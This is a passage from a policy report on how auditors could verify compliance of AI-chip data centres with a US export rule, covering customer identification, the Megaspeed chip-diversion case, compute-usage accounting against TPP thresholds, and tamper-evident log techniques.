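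Operators sometimes accidentally lose the record of where a user connected from. Users often enter a cluster through a gateway, and the servers behind it then record only the gateway's internal address. The operator can trace the connection to its origin only if it keeps the gateway's log and can match those entries to the servers' entries.

Response times can help locate users, as they do chips. If a user's device answers a cluster in Kuala Lumpur in 5 ms, it is within about 500 km and cannot be in Shenzhen, some 2,500 km away. If the logged address in Singapore answers a test signal in 5 ms but the user's own software never answers in under 45 ms, the Singapore machine may be relaying traffic from much further away. A poor wireless connection could cause the same delay, so the delay is a lead rather than proof of relaying.

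Timing can't reveal that someone is using a remote desktop. If the Shenzhen engineer uses one to start the session from a computer in Singapore, both the address and the delay will correctly show that the session began in Singapore. The evidence of where he was sitting is in the remote desktop's log, which the customer usually holds.

A managed device is a computer that a company has enrolled, configured and given its own certificate. If the device keeps the certificate's key in a security chip, copying the key to another computer is difficult, so the operator has good evidence of which laptop connected, but much weaker evidence of who was using it. In a US case that ended with a prison sentence in July 2025, an Arizona woman kept employers' laptops at her home so that North Korean IT workers could use them remotely and seem to be in the United States. The strength of the evidence also depends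 on who enrols the devices, because a customer that wants to admit outsiders can enrol their laptops too.

Strong authentication adds evidence about the person. A hardware security key signs a random number when somebody touches it, often after entering a PIN. It can't be emailed like a password, so a login shows that the user had that particular hardware key. The operator can link the key to a screened person, though that person could still lend it to a colleague. Programs usually log in with a key file or a long password instead, and anyone who obtains a copy can use it from anywhere. Each session record should include the login method, because an auditor can tell very little about who sent a customer's jobs if, for example, 80 per cent of them came in through one shared key file.

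A fixed private link is a circuit that a telecoms carrier installs between a customer's premises and the data centre. The carrier's order and installation records give the street address at each end, and the carrier has no obvious reason to falsify them. This is probably the best evidence of the four about where traffic enters, but the customer's office may itself be connected to its parent's network in Hangzhou. A licence condition could therefore require the customer to show which machines can reach the link. That would be excessive for a customer renting eight chips but seems reasonable for one renting several hundred, and only customers of roughly that size matter much for the threshold.

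An enrolled laptop, a hardware key and a private link from Lion's Singapore office would together give an auditor a very good idea of where a session began, but they would not reveal Lion's parent company in Hangzhou.

### Who the customer is

Avellar and Grunewald list what an exporter should collect about buyers in high-risk cases, and a data centre could use the same list for its tenants. The know-your-customer (KYC) file would contain the company's legal name, registration number and address, and name its directors, top executives and large shareholders. It would also list the company's parents, subsidiaries and beneficial owners, with their shareholdings. Beneficial owners are the people who ultimately own or control a company, even if the shares are in someone else's name. Finally, the file would state the intended use and the location of the computing, and include signed assurances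 that the use is not for the military or for weapons of mass destruction.

Most of this information comes from the customer. It is stronger evidence when somebody has checked it against a source the customer doesn't control, so the file should record the source and date of each answer. "Parent: Singapore (customer's statement)" and "Parent: Singapore (registry extract, 4 May)" look similar in a summary, but only the second is evidence of more than what the customer wrote.

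**Ownership tracing** follows the shareholders upwards until there are none left. Suppose a British Virgin Islands company owns 60 per cent of Lion, a Cayman company owns 60 per cent of that company, and the Hangzhou company owns 60 per cent of the Cayman one. A majority shareholder normally controls a company, so control runs up the whole chain and the Hangzhou company is Lion's ultimate parent. But multiplying the three shares gives it only a 21.6 per cent interest in Lion, so a form that asks only for interests of 25 per cent or more, calculated this way, would leave it out.

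Ownership is often harder to trace offshore, where the public may not be able to see who owns a company. A nominee holds shares on somebody else's behalf, so the registry extract is genuine but misleading. An auditor who suspects a nominee can look at who pays the company's bills, who guarantees its debts and who can replace its directors. Commercial platforms automate much of the search, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that a platform with old or incomplete data may miss a well-hidden owner.

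*List screening* compares the names in the file with government lists, including the Entity List, the Treasury Department's sanctions lists and BIS's lists of denied, unverified and military end users. It is cheap and quick to repeat, but it cannot determine whether a customer meets the headquarters test, because most Chinese companies are on none of these lists even though they count under § 744.24. A listing may also cover a parent but not its subsidiary. In September 2025, BIS adopted a rule that extended listings to companies at least half owned by listed parties. It suspended the rule for a year that November, so an auditor should check whether it is now in force.

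Checking the customer's line of business can show whether the declared use makes sense. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a biology laboratory with unusually high computing use. They rate the method's effectiveness as low because a front company can pick a line of business that justifies a lot of computing. Resellers are particularly hard to check this way because "cloud services" explains a chip order of any size, so the check is of little use until it covers the reseller's own customers.

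An audit of the KYC process tests whether staff did these checks and whether they avoided learning inconvenient facts. BIS's guidance calls such avoidance "self-blinding", and one form of it is telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing their plans. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit auditors for this work and use software to find customers who have no KYC report for purchases that require one. The equivalent for a data centre would be to compare the KYC files with the billing accounts. If 140 customers pay and only 131 have files, the auditor can start with the other nine.

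A complete set of files may still be wrong, so the auditor should also redo the ownership tracing for a random sample without looking at the operator's answers. If the auditor finds a Chinese parent in two of twenty cases that the operator marked as clear, the operator's total for § 744.24 is probably too low.

### Changes of owner and sublet capacity

A KYC check describes the customer only on the date of the check. Suppose Lion had a Singaporean parent when it signed up on 10 January, and the Hangzhou company bought control on 1 March. If the operator reviews customers once a year, it won't discover the change for 315 days. Lion's 900 chips, at a TPP of 16,000 each, total 14,400,000, so the site could be above the threshold of 12,000,000 for most of the year while every file looks correct.

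The contract can require customers to report a change of control within, say, ten days, and some registries and data services send alerts when a company's filings change. The operator could also repeat the check whenever a customer asks for a larger quota or a new company starts paying the bill. These steps won't reveal a secret side agreement, but they would catch an ordinary takeover, which is probably the more common reason a file goes out of date.

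If Lion sublets 300 of its chips to six other companies, the operator's file still describes Lion accurately but no longer covers everyone using the chips. The operator's contract can ban subletting without consent, or it can require the reseller to run the same KYC checks on its tenants and hand over a list showing each tenant's ultimate parent, number of chips, and start and end dates. The second option is more realistic for companies whose whole business is resale.

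An operator can itself look for signs of subletting. A customer with forty employees may have logins from six unrelated companies' networks, or it may advertise chips by the hour on its website. An auditor could also try to rent capacity from the reseller under an invented company's name and see what questions it asks. This test purchase would be better evidence of the reseller's KYC checks than its written policy, but the contract should permit it in advance.

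### The 2024 proposal on customer identification

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make American IaaS providers identify their foreign customers. The rule would also have applied to foreign resellers of American services, through the providers that supply them. The records were to include:

- the customer's name and the names of its beneficial owners;
- its principal place of business, the jurisdiction under whose laws it was organised, and the places where it would use the service;
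- the means and source of payment, such as a card or account number;
- email addresses and telephone numbers;
- the IP addresses used to access or administer the account, with the date and time of each access or administrative action.

The last item is very close to a session record. But it was tied to the ongoing verification of who owned or controlled the account, so a provider might have argued that it did not need to log every job. Providers would have kept the records for two years after the customer closed the account or last used it.

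The proposal had a surprising gap for § 744.24, because it did not ask directly for the headquarters of the customer's ultimate parent. It defined a beneficial owner as an individual who has substantial control of the customer or owns at least 25 per cent of it. Lion could have filled in every field truthfully with a Singapore address and the name of a wealthy shareholder, without mentioning Hangzhou. The rule would also not have covered a Malaysian operator that owned its chips and did not resell an American service.

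Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. The proposal would also have required reporting of foreign customers' training of large AI models, based partly on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The customer identification rules were based on an earlier order, from January 2021. Those rules are still a decent template for a licence condition if the parent's headquarters is added, but nobody has evidence of how they would have worked.

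The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority over the rental itself. According to Avellar and Grunewald, it would let BIS regulate remote access to advanced computing where national security or foreign policy is at risk. The House passed its version in January 2026, and the Act was still before Congress in July. It isn't clear how much of the Act's wording the December defence bill adopts.

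As introduced in the House, the Act defined remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than where the item is. That definition apparently would not cover engineers who flew to Malaysia and worked inside the data centre. It would cover both the Danish chemist and Lion's engineers, so BIS would still have to decide which customers need a licence and what evidence proves their identity.

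### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed International, a cloud company based in Singapore, was at different times Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia and the subject of a US criminal investigation. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of the company's origins. A Chinese gaming company, 7Road, sold its Singapore subsidiary to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, who also uses the name Alice Huang. In November 2023, Huang's company sold Megaspeed to a Singaporean shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong. Four days later, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner.

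Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. By November 2025 it had imported around 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, according to customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia. It did not explain where the money came from.

US investigators were looking into whether Megaspeed had smuggled chips into China, and whether it was really a Chinese company, in which case the shipments would have needed a US licence even if every chip had stayed in Malaysia. Megaspeed denied wrongdoing. It also rented chips to Alibaba. Such rentals were generally considered legal at the time if the chips were outside China. Since November 2026, such a rental would count towards the threshold.

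Nvidia said it had inspected Megaspeed's data centres several times and accounted for all the chips. It also said Megaspeed was wholly owned and operated outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. Bloomberg found no clear evidence of transfers to China, but it did find a mismatch between the imports and the data centres supposed to hold them. Epoch AI, a research group, describes the suggested gap as tens of thousands of chips. Senator Cotton's office, in a letter to the Commerce Secretary (2025), called the case a diversion of chips to China, citing a press report.

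Nvidia's account became less reassuring a year later. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on 3 December 2026 that the company had stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 after Megaspeed resisted inspections, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Both accounts can be true if Megaspeed refused at first and cooperated later. Still, Nvidia had a commercial interest in a clean result, and *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang has admitted to an affair with Alice Huang. An auditor would want a second inspector with no such commercial or personal ties.

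The official checks are hard to interpret because the agencies have published little about them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), Commerce began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. BIS agents visited Megaspeed in June with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. The statement does not give the result of the visit or announce any charges. Singaporean police took part, but the main data centres were in Malaysia, so the agents may have seen an office and few or no chips.

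Megaspeed said in a December 2025 statement that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia over six months had confirmed there was no evidence of violations, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). BIS has not published such a finding. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that Singapore has since February 2025 been conducting a separate investigation into possible false declarations over server purchases.

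Outsiders who tried to trace the ownership did not get much further. Straits Times reporters visited the address of Tan's investment company and found a co-working space, where the receptionist had no record of the company (Cheong and Lim, 2025, *The Megaspeed Mystery*). Many legitimate companies have minimal offices, but this one was supposedly a parent of a multibillion-dollar chip buyer. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that used corporate records and trade data, concluded only that Megaspeed's web of beneficial owners "may have ties" to China. Journalists and investigators had been looking into the company for years, so an operator's compliance clerk with access to a company registry is unlikely to find out more.

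List screening would have helped very little, because BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. The listing also names six other companies, including a Malaysian subsidiary called Speedmatrix, which a search for "Megaspeed" would miss. BIS cited a significant risk of diversion, which is a weaker claim than a finding that diversion took place.

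Bloomberg found that Megaspeed still imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after Nvidia's cut-off (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Some may have come from other sellers. The New York Times had reported that Megaspeed bought many of its chips from Aivres, an American subsidiary of the Chinese company Inspur. Inspur is on the Entity List, but the restriction did not extend to Aivres, as heise online's *MSI* explains. Screening only Aivres's own name would therefore have found no match on the list.

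Two reports in late 2026 added more direct evidence. Reuters reviewed internal records showing $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware, some of them with an Alibaba subsidiary, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). This total is not comparable with the $4.6 billion in imports, because a contract may never lead to a delivery and the same servers can appear in both a purchase and a sale. Bloomberg reported that restricted Nvidia chips were in a Chinese data centre linked to Alice Huang, and traced one rack to the server maker Gigabyte, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*. This is much stronger evidence that restricted chips reached China than a gap in customs data, but a former executive's link to the data centre does not by itself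 prove that the rack passed through Megaspeed.

By early December 2026, it was still not publicly known where all of Megaspeed's chips were, who had paid for them, or which companies had used them and when. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Even an honest count would show only where the chips are. To establish who paid for them and who used them when, investigators would need the bank records behind the purchases and a dated list of tenants, preferably with copies from the tenants themselves.

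## Records of how much computing each customer uses

The auditor needs usage records to find out how many chips the company from Hangzhou had, because a dated list of tenants and their ultimate parents doesn't show this. Usage records measure both how many chips a customer could use at one moment and how much work it did over a period. The threshold in § 744.24 limits the first, whereas a licence that restricts the training of large models may depend on the second.

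### Where the figures come from

| Record | Who produces it | Usual detail | What it exposes about the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler allocations | The operator, or the customer if it rents whole servers | Account, number of chips, start and end of each job | Working patterns, and often project names, because engineers put them in job names |
| Bills | The operator's finance staff | Chip-hours or reserved chips per month | Little beyond its spending |
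| Chip utilisation | Monitoring software on the servers | A reading per chip every few seconds or minutes | The rhythm of the work, and sometimes the kind of model |
| Power draw | The landlord's or operator's meters, and sensors in the servers | A reading per rack or server | When it is busy |
| Network traffic | The operator's switches and the telecoms carrier | Addresses, times and volumes, often from a sample of the traffic | Whom it exchanges data with, and how much |

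Scheduler allocations are usually the best place to start because they give the number of chips allocated and the times. If a customer rents whole servers and runs its own scheduler on them, the records may show only that the operator handed over 64 servers. That is enough for a capacity count, since the customer can use all 512 chips in them at any time. Some systems also keep little history. Kubernetes, for example, deletes its event records after an hour by default, so the operator has to copy them elsewhere to keep them.

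Bills are useful because customers check them too and will complain if they are billed for more chips than they received, though probably not if they are billed for fewer. Bills also omit whatever the operator gives away, such as trial credits or servers lent to a sister company. The auditor should ask for the quantities behind each invoice, because discounts make it hard to calculate the number of chips from the amount charged.

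Utilisation figures are easy to misread. On Nvidia's chips, the "GPU utilisation" shown by common monitoring tools is the share of time the chip was running any program. A chip that spends most of the day waiting for data can show 100 per cent while doing a tenth of the arithmetic it is capable of. More detailed counters exist, but the operator has to choose to collect them, and a customer with full control of a server can switch the monitoring off.

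Power readings are less detailed, but they often come from a different company. A server with eight H100s draws at most about 10 kilowatts, so 64 such servers draw up to about 650 kilowatts. If the operator reports that those servers were off throughout August but the landlord's meter shows an average of 400 kilowatts, somebody was using them, though the meter can't show who.

Network records show the size and destination of transfers even when encryption hides the contents. They are probably the most commercially sensitive of the five, because a list of addresses can reveal a customer's suppliers and clients.

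An auditor can check the capacity threshold without most of this detail. For each customer, the auditor needs only the number of chips of each model and when that number changed, which reveals little more than an invoice does. The auditor needs the more intrusive records when a licence depends on the kind of work being done.

### Work done over a period

Four numbers give the amount of work:

total operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

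Utilisation here means the share of the chip's peak arithmetic that the customer achieved, not the figure on the monitoring screen.

Suppose a customer rents 512 H100s for 30 days, and the scheduler shows jobs running on all of them for 25 of those days, or 2,160,000 seconds. Each H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation, the total is 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,160,000 × 512, or about 4.4 × 10²³ operations.

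The auditor will usually have to assume the 40 per cent figure. It is a reasonable guess for a well-run training job (Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024), but a badly tuned one might reach only half that. The table shows how the answer changes under different assumptions.

| What the auditor has | Assumed utilisation | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler record, 25 active days | 20% | 2.2 × 10²³ |
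| Scheduler record, 25 active days | 40% | 4.4 × 10²³ |
| Scheduler record, 25 active days | 60% | 6.6 × 10²³ |
| Bill only, 30 days | 60% | 7.9 × 10²³ |
| Bill only, 30 days | 100% | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

The last row is an upper limit on how much computing the customer could have done with 16-bit numbers. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the auditor also needs to know which format the customer used.

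If a licence capped the training of one model at 10²⁴ operations, 512 chips running continuously would reach the cap in 114 days at 20 per cent utilisation, 57 days at 40 per cent and 38 days at 60 per cent. An operator and a regulator could disagree about which figure applies. A regulator who wants such a cap should either require the finer counters or write an assumed utilisation into the licence.

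### Capacity at one moment

This uncertainty does not affect the 12,000,000 figure in § 744.24, because aggregate TPP is a sum of chip ratings and does not depend on how heavily or how long the chips are used. The figure is a rate, although BIS's phrase "significant volume" of computing power sounds like an amount of work.

The difference is large in practice. A customer that has 758 H100s for one afternoon appears to be above the threshold. A customer with 757 is below it however long it keeps them, although in about four years, at 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would do the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations that Meta reported for its largest Llama 3 model.

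Those two counts use a TPP of 15,832 per chip, which is the H100's peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers multiplied by eight. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* roughly supports this figure, equating a quota of 790,000,000 TPP with about 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 TPP each.

- 757 × 15,832 = 11,984,824, which is below the threshold.
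- 758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656, which is above it by 656.

The margin is so small that rounding matters. The H100's published 16-bit speed gives a rating of 989 × 16, or 15,824, and at that rating 758 chips would total 11,994,592 and stay below the threshold. The EAR use the highest rating a chip reaches at any bit length, so 15,832 is the better figure, but an operator this close to the threshold should get the manufacturer's rating in writing. These chips normally come eight to a server, so the practical limit is 94 full servers, or 752 chips.

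The auditor also needs the exact chip model. The version of the H100 sold as a plug-in card is slower, with a TPP of about 12,100, so up to 991 fit under the threshold. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so only 333 fit. An inventory that lists only "900 Nvidia GPUs" therefore doesn't show whether they are under the threshold.

A monthly total can hide the peak. Suppose that one customer runs three projects in March:

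| Project | Chips | Dates | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 1 to 20 March | 8,000 |
| B | 300 | 10 to 31 March | 6,600 |
| C | 200 | 18 to 25 March | 1,600 |

The bill shows 16,200 chip-days, an average of about 523 chips and 8.3 million TPP. But from 18 to 20 March all three projects were running, and together they used 900 chips, or 14.2 million TPP. To find the peak, the auditor sorts all the start and end times, adds the chips at each start, subtracts them at each end, and notes the highest running total. The calculation needs these times, which many invoices leave out. If BIS decides that a customer's quota counts even when unused, the auditor can run the same calculation on the history of quotas.

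### One customer or all restricted customers

BIS uses both "an entity" and "companies", which leaves open whether the 12,000,000 figure applies to each restricted customer separately or to all of them together. The law firm Wiley describes computing power provided to "an entity" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) refers to companies.

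Some evidence supports counting each company's chips separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses the singular in the sentence that introduces § 744.24(a)(1), and says it is worried about computing power at a level that a company could use to train or run advanced models. Ten unrelated companies with 80 chips each don't obviously pose that danger.

On the other hand, the rule attaches the licence requirement to a data centre and what it provides, which is consistent with using a single total for the building. Morrison Foerster's advice to consider separating D:5 and Macau customers' computing from everyone else's makes the most sense if those customers count as a group. A single total would also be harder to evade by dividing one company's work among several tenants that look unrelated.

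The plural may just be loose drafting, so the wording alone doesn't settle which count applies. An auditor should calculate both totals and report any site where they lead to different conclusions. Even when customers are counted separately, it would be sensible to combine those that share an ultimate parent, because otherwise a company could avoid the threshold by setting up a second subsidiary.

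### Linked data centres

Suppose an operator has 512 H100s at one site and 300 at another, all rented to restricted customers. The first site provides 8,105,984 TPP and the second 4,749,600. Each is well below the threshold, but together they provide 12,855,584. The result depends on whether the sites count as linked and, if there are two customers, on the question BIS has left open.

| Who rents the chips | Sites not linked | Linked, each customer counted separately | Linked, all restricted customers counted together |
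|---|---|---|---|
| One customer rents all 812 | Below at both sites | Above | Above |
| One rents 512, an unrelated one rents 300 | Below at both sites | Below | Above |

Morrison Foerster defines data centres as linked when a network lets them pool their resources, spread work between them and copy data as if they were one facility. Read literally, the definition requires all three. Two sites under one scheduler that moves jobs and copies files between them would then be linked, but sharing only a billing system and a login page would not be enough. Most operators with several sites are probably somewhere in between.

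The scheduler's configuration shows whether one queue can place jobs at either site. The storage system's settings show which data it copies automatically, and the carrier's contract gives the capacity of any private line. Network records can show whether the sites use these connections. Light traffic doesn't prove that the sites are separate, because the definition seems to concern what the facilities can do together as well as what a given customer did. An operator that wants its sites counted separately should be able to show that they have separate schedulers and storage.

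BIS had good reason to count linked sites together. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training, in which chips in different places work on the same model, could let several groups of around 5,000 chips do one large training run. If a customer rents 512 chips from one company and 300 from another, and connects them itself over the internet, neither operator's records show all 812. Steady heavy traffic to another data centre would suggest such a link, but only someone with both operators' customer lists, in practice a regulator, could work out the total.

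### The compute provisioning audit

Avellar and Grunewald use the term "compute provisioning audit" for a check of the computing capacity that a cloud company supplies to its customers. They rate the method as relatively invasive, of medium effectiveness and novel, meaning that it could work with existing technology but nobody uses it for export controls yet.

1. The operator gives the auditor an inventory of chips by exact model and site, and the auditor checks it against the evidence of where the chips are.
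2. For every chip, the auditor establishes who had it at each moment of the period: a customer, the operator's own staff, a repair team or nobody.
3. The auditor replaces each customer's name with that of its ultimate parent and marks the restricted ones.
4. The auditor calculates the peak TPP for each restricted parent and for all of them together, at each site and across linked sites.
5. The auditor tests a sample of the allocations against bills and power readings.

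Step 2 includes idle chips and the operator's own use because an unexplained gap could hide a customer. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar method, which they call compute accounting, for verifying that a data centre has not carried out a forbidden training run. The data centre records what its chips did, a verifier checks the record, and the data centre then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation.

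Where there is a limit on capacity, the auditor has to check how many chips are unexplained at each moment and can't rely on the monthly percentage of chip-hours that the records explain. A cluster of 1,024 chips has 737,280 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the records explain 95 per cent of them, 36,864 are left over. Spread evenly over the month, those hours equal 51 chips in constant use, far below the limit. But they could also be the entire cluster running for a day and a half, with a total processing performance (TPP) of 16.2 million.

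A verifier could test the register by running part of a declared job again and comparing the results. This would be strong evidence, but Scher and Thiergart say it needs a data centre that all parties trust not to leak the code or data, which they consider a demanding requirement. A commercial customer would probably refuse to hand over its training code for a routine audit. The auditor doesn't need the code to count capacity, because the number of chips is the same whatever program ran on them.

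### What kind of work the chips were doing

The threshold covers both training a model and serving it (running the finished model to answer users' requests). BIS says it wants to restrict computing power at a level sufficient for either. Some licence terms treat the two differently, and activity records can help tell them apart. In a typical large training run, hundreds of chips work in step for days, exchange a lot of data with each other and regularly save large files. A chatbot's chips are usually busier when its users are awake, and they exchange many small messages with outside computers.

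The usage patterns of training and serving increasingly overlap. Developers now train many models by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the good attempts. Much of that training consists of running the model, so it can look like serving. A company that uses a finished model to process millions of documents overnight keeps its chips as steadily busy as a training run does.

Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that identifying computing work from outside measurements, such as power consumption, would probably be difficult. They were considering a state with ample resources that wants to deceive the verifier, and most cloud customers have neither the means nor the motive to do that. Identification is easier if the verifier has temporary access to the code, because the verifier can then record measurements of known jobs on the same machines and train a classifier on them.

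An auditor who is offered a classifier should ask for its false negative and false positive rates, and what kinds of jobs it was tested on. Suppose a cluster runs 5,000 jobs in a quarter, ten of which are forbidden training. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of forbidden jobs and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the others would flag nine forbidden jobs and about 150 permitted ones. Its flags might still help the auditor choose which customers to question, but they would not prove a violation. Error rates measured on users who had nothing to hide would also be too low for a customer who disguises a job by slowing it down or adding dummy work.

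The operator could instead make the forbidden work impractical. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on the data passing in and out of a group of chips especially promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but a very slow one to everything else. The slow connection can carry the text of a chatbot's answers, but not the far larger volumes of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. An inspector could check the limit by looking at the cables and network equipment, without seeing any code. The customer could still train smaller models within one group, so the limit suits a licence that restricts large training runs better than one that bans all training.

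A tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip could also compare the chip's memory with the declared job. This would give much better evidence than power readings, but the operator would have to fit one to every chip.

Even a perfect record of activity would seldom establish the purpose of the work. A company that designs medicines and one that designs nerve agents could run the same program on the same number of chips for the same number of days. An auditor has to look for evidence of purpose in the customer's contract, data and line of business.

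Section 744.24 has an exception for commercial recommender systems, so it matters what the chips are used for. Suppose Lion Analytics, the Singapore company with a parent in Hangzhou, says that 300 of its 900 H100s choose products to show shoppers on a website. Excluding those chips would lower Lion's total from 14.2 million TPP to 9.5 million, which is below the threshold. Telemetry alone is unlikely to settle whether the exception applies, because some companies now build recommender systems much as they build language models. Better evidence would be network records showing that the 300 chips answer requests from the shop's servers, along with scheduler settings that stop Lion's other projects from using them. Without those settings, Lion could move the chips to other work within minutes.

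Small prohibited uses are nearly impossible to find in usage records. Lion's 900 chips provide 648,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. Adapting an existing model for a military customer might take eight chips two days, which is 384 chip-hours, or about 0.06 per cent of the total. An auditor looking through the month's totals would almost certainly miss that job, but an investigator who already had the account name and the date could find it in the scheduler's records.

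## Protecting logs against alteration and omission

The investigator will find that job only if the scheduler recorded it and nobody has edited the entry since. The operator under audit runs the scheduler, and usually the servers that store its records, so it writes most of the evidence about itself. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) starts from the same problem, in which an untrusted party is the only author of the log and also signs it. The operator's signature then shows only that the log came from the operator.

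Suppose Lion Analytics used 900 H100s on 14 March, or 14.2 million TPP, which is above the threshold in § 744.24. The operator could hide this by changing 900 to 700 in June, when it hears that an auditor is coming. It could also enter 700 on the day, or leave Lion's job out of the log. An auditor has to check whether the records have changed, whether they were true when the operator wrote them, and whether any are missing. Cryptography is very good at exposing later changes but helps much less with the other two problems.

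| Technique | Unchanged since writing? | True when written? | None missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain or Merkle tree, with the latest hash held outside | Strong evidence | No help | Reveals only entries removed later |
| Outside timestamp | Strong evidence for the version it covers | No help | No help |
| Write-once storage | Good, if the storage works as designed | No help | Prevents later deletion |
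| Separate log custodian | Good, unless the custodian colludes | Little help | Reveals gaps and silent servers |
| Attestation of the logging software | Little help | Some evidence | Some, for sessions that pass through that software |
| Comparison with other companies' records | Some evidence | Good, if the companies are independent | The best evidence available |

### How a later edit shows up

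A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, typically 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if somebody edits an entry, its hash no longer matches the one recorded in the next. But an operator that controls the whole log can recalculate every later hash, and the new chain will pass verification. *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening genetic engineering by AI agents, describes this weakness in its own log. It also points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so if the operator deletes the last 50 entries, the rest will still pass. To detect either change, the auditor must already hold the latest hash and the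 number of entries, and must keep them where the operator can't reach them.

A Merkle tree combines the hashes in pairs instead of in a line. Suppose the scheduler's log for 14 March has four entries:

1. 09:00, Lion starts using 900 chips.
2. 10:15, the Danish drug company starts using 64 chips.
3. 16:40, the drug company releases its 64 chips.
4. 18:00, Lion releases its 900 chips.

These entries have the hashes A, B, C and D. The operator hashes A and B together to get G, and C and D together to get H. It then hashes G and H together to get the root, R, and sends R to the auditor that evening.

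In June, the operator changes 900 to 700 in entry 1. This changes A, which changes G, which changes the root. When the auditor recalculates the root from the four entries, the result doesn't match the R from March. The auditor knows that somebody changed the log, but not what it contained before.

The tree also lets the operator prove that one entry is in the log without showing the others. To prove that entry 1 is there, the operator gives the auditor the entry, B and H. The auditor hashes the entry to get A, combines A with B to get G, and combines G with H. If the result is R, entry 1 was in the log in March, and the auditor has not seen the drug company's entries. But entries this short are easy to guess, so an auditor could hash likely versions of entry 2 until one produced B. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

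These proofs stay small as the log grows. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach needed a proof of about 3 kilobytes, whereas a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. The auditor can also check that a longer log still contains the old one. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes public logs for website certificates and includes an example in which a four-entry log grows to seven. The operator supplies one new hash that covers the three added entries. If the old root, R, combined with that hash gives the new root, the first four entries are unchanged.

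The operator can still alter any entry until it sends the root that covers it, which gives it up to a day with daily roots and up to an hour with hourly ones. A year of hourly roots is 8,760 hashes, or about 280 kilobytes, so size is no reason to send them less often. Somebody also has to check the roots. Crosby and Wallach warn that an operator that knows nobody will examine a particular root can tamper with the entries under it without being caught.

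An operator might also keep two logs and send the root of one to BIS and the root of the other to Lion. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator can show different versions of a log to different readers. The readers can detect this by comparing the roots they hold, which is easiest if the operator has to publish each one.

Some older methods depend on a more honest operator. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect the log entries that a machine made before an attacker captured it. This helps if an outsider breaks into the cluster or someone bribes an administrator after logging has begun, but not if the company intended to deceive the regulator from the start.

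### Who keeps the logs

A timestamping service signs a file's hash together with the current time, which proves that the file existed by then. But the operator could get timestamps for two versions of the March log, one listing 900 chips and one listing 700, and later produce whichever suits it. The auditor therefore needs a single numbered sequence of roots in which there can be only one entry for 14 March.

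*RFC 9943*, an internet standard published in June 2026 by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes outside services that can keep such a sequence. The service checks who signed a statement, adds it to a list that only grows, and returns a signed receipt. The standard compares registration to the work of a notary and states that it proves who made a statement, not that the statement is true. The operator can register just a hash, so its customers' names never leave its own systems. The standard focuses on software supply chains but says the design would also work for hardware.

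Some cloud platforms already produce hashes of their own logs, and an operator may offer these as proof that the logs are unaltered. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a paper on audit trails for AI agents, notes that Amazon's version relies on trust in Amazon, which fails if Amazon is a party to the dispute. The same applies to any operator that rents out its own chips. An auditor should ask where the hashes are stored, because they prove very little if they stay on the operator's servers.

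Write-once storage accepts new entries but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones before a set date. It is a sensible precaution, especially if entries stay locked for as long as the licence requires records to be kept. Crosby and Wallach observe that such devices are secure only if they work correctly, which the auditor has to take on trust. The operator can also remove the disks, although an inspector would notice a missing disk more easily than a deleted entry.

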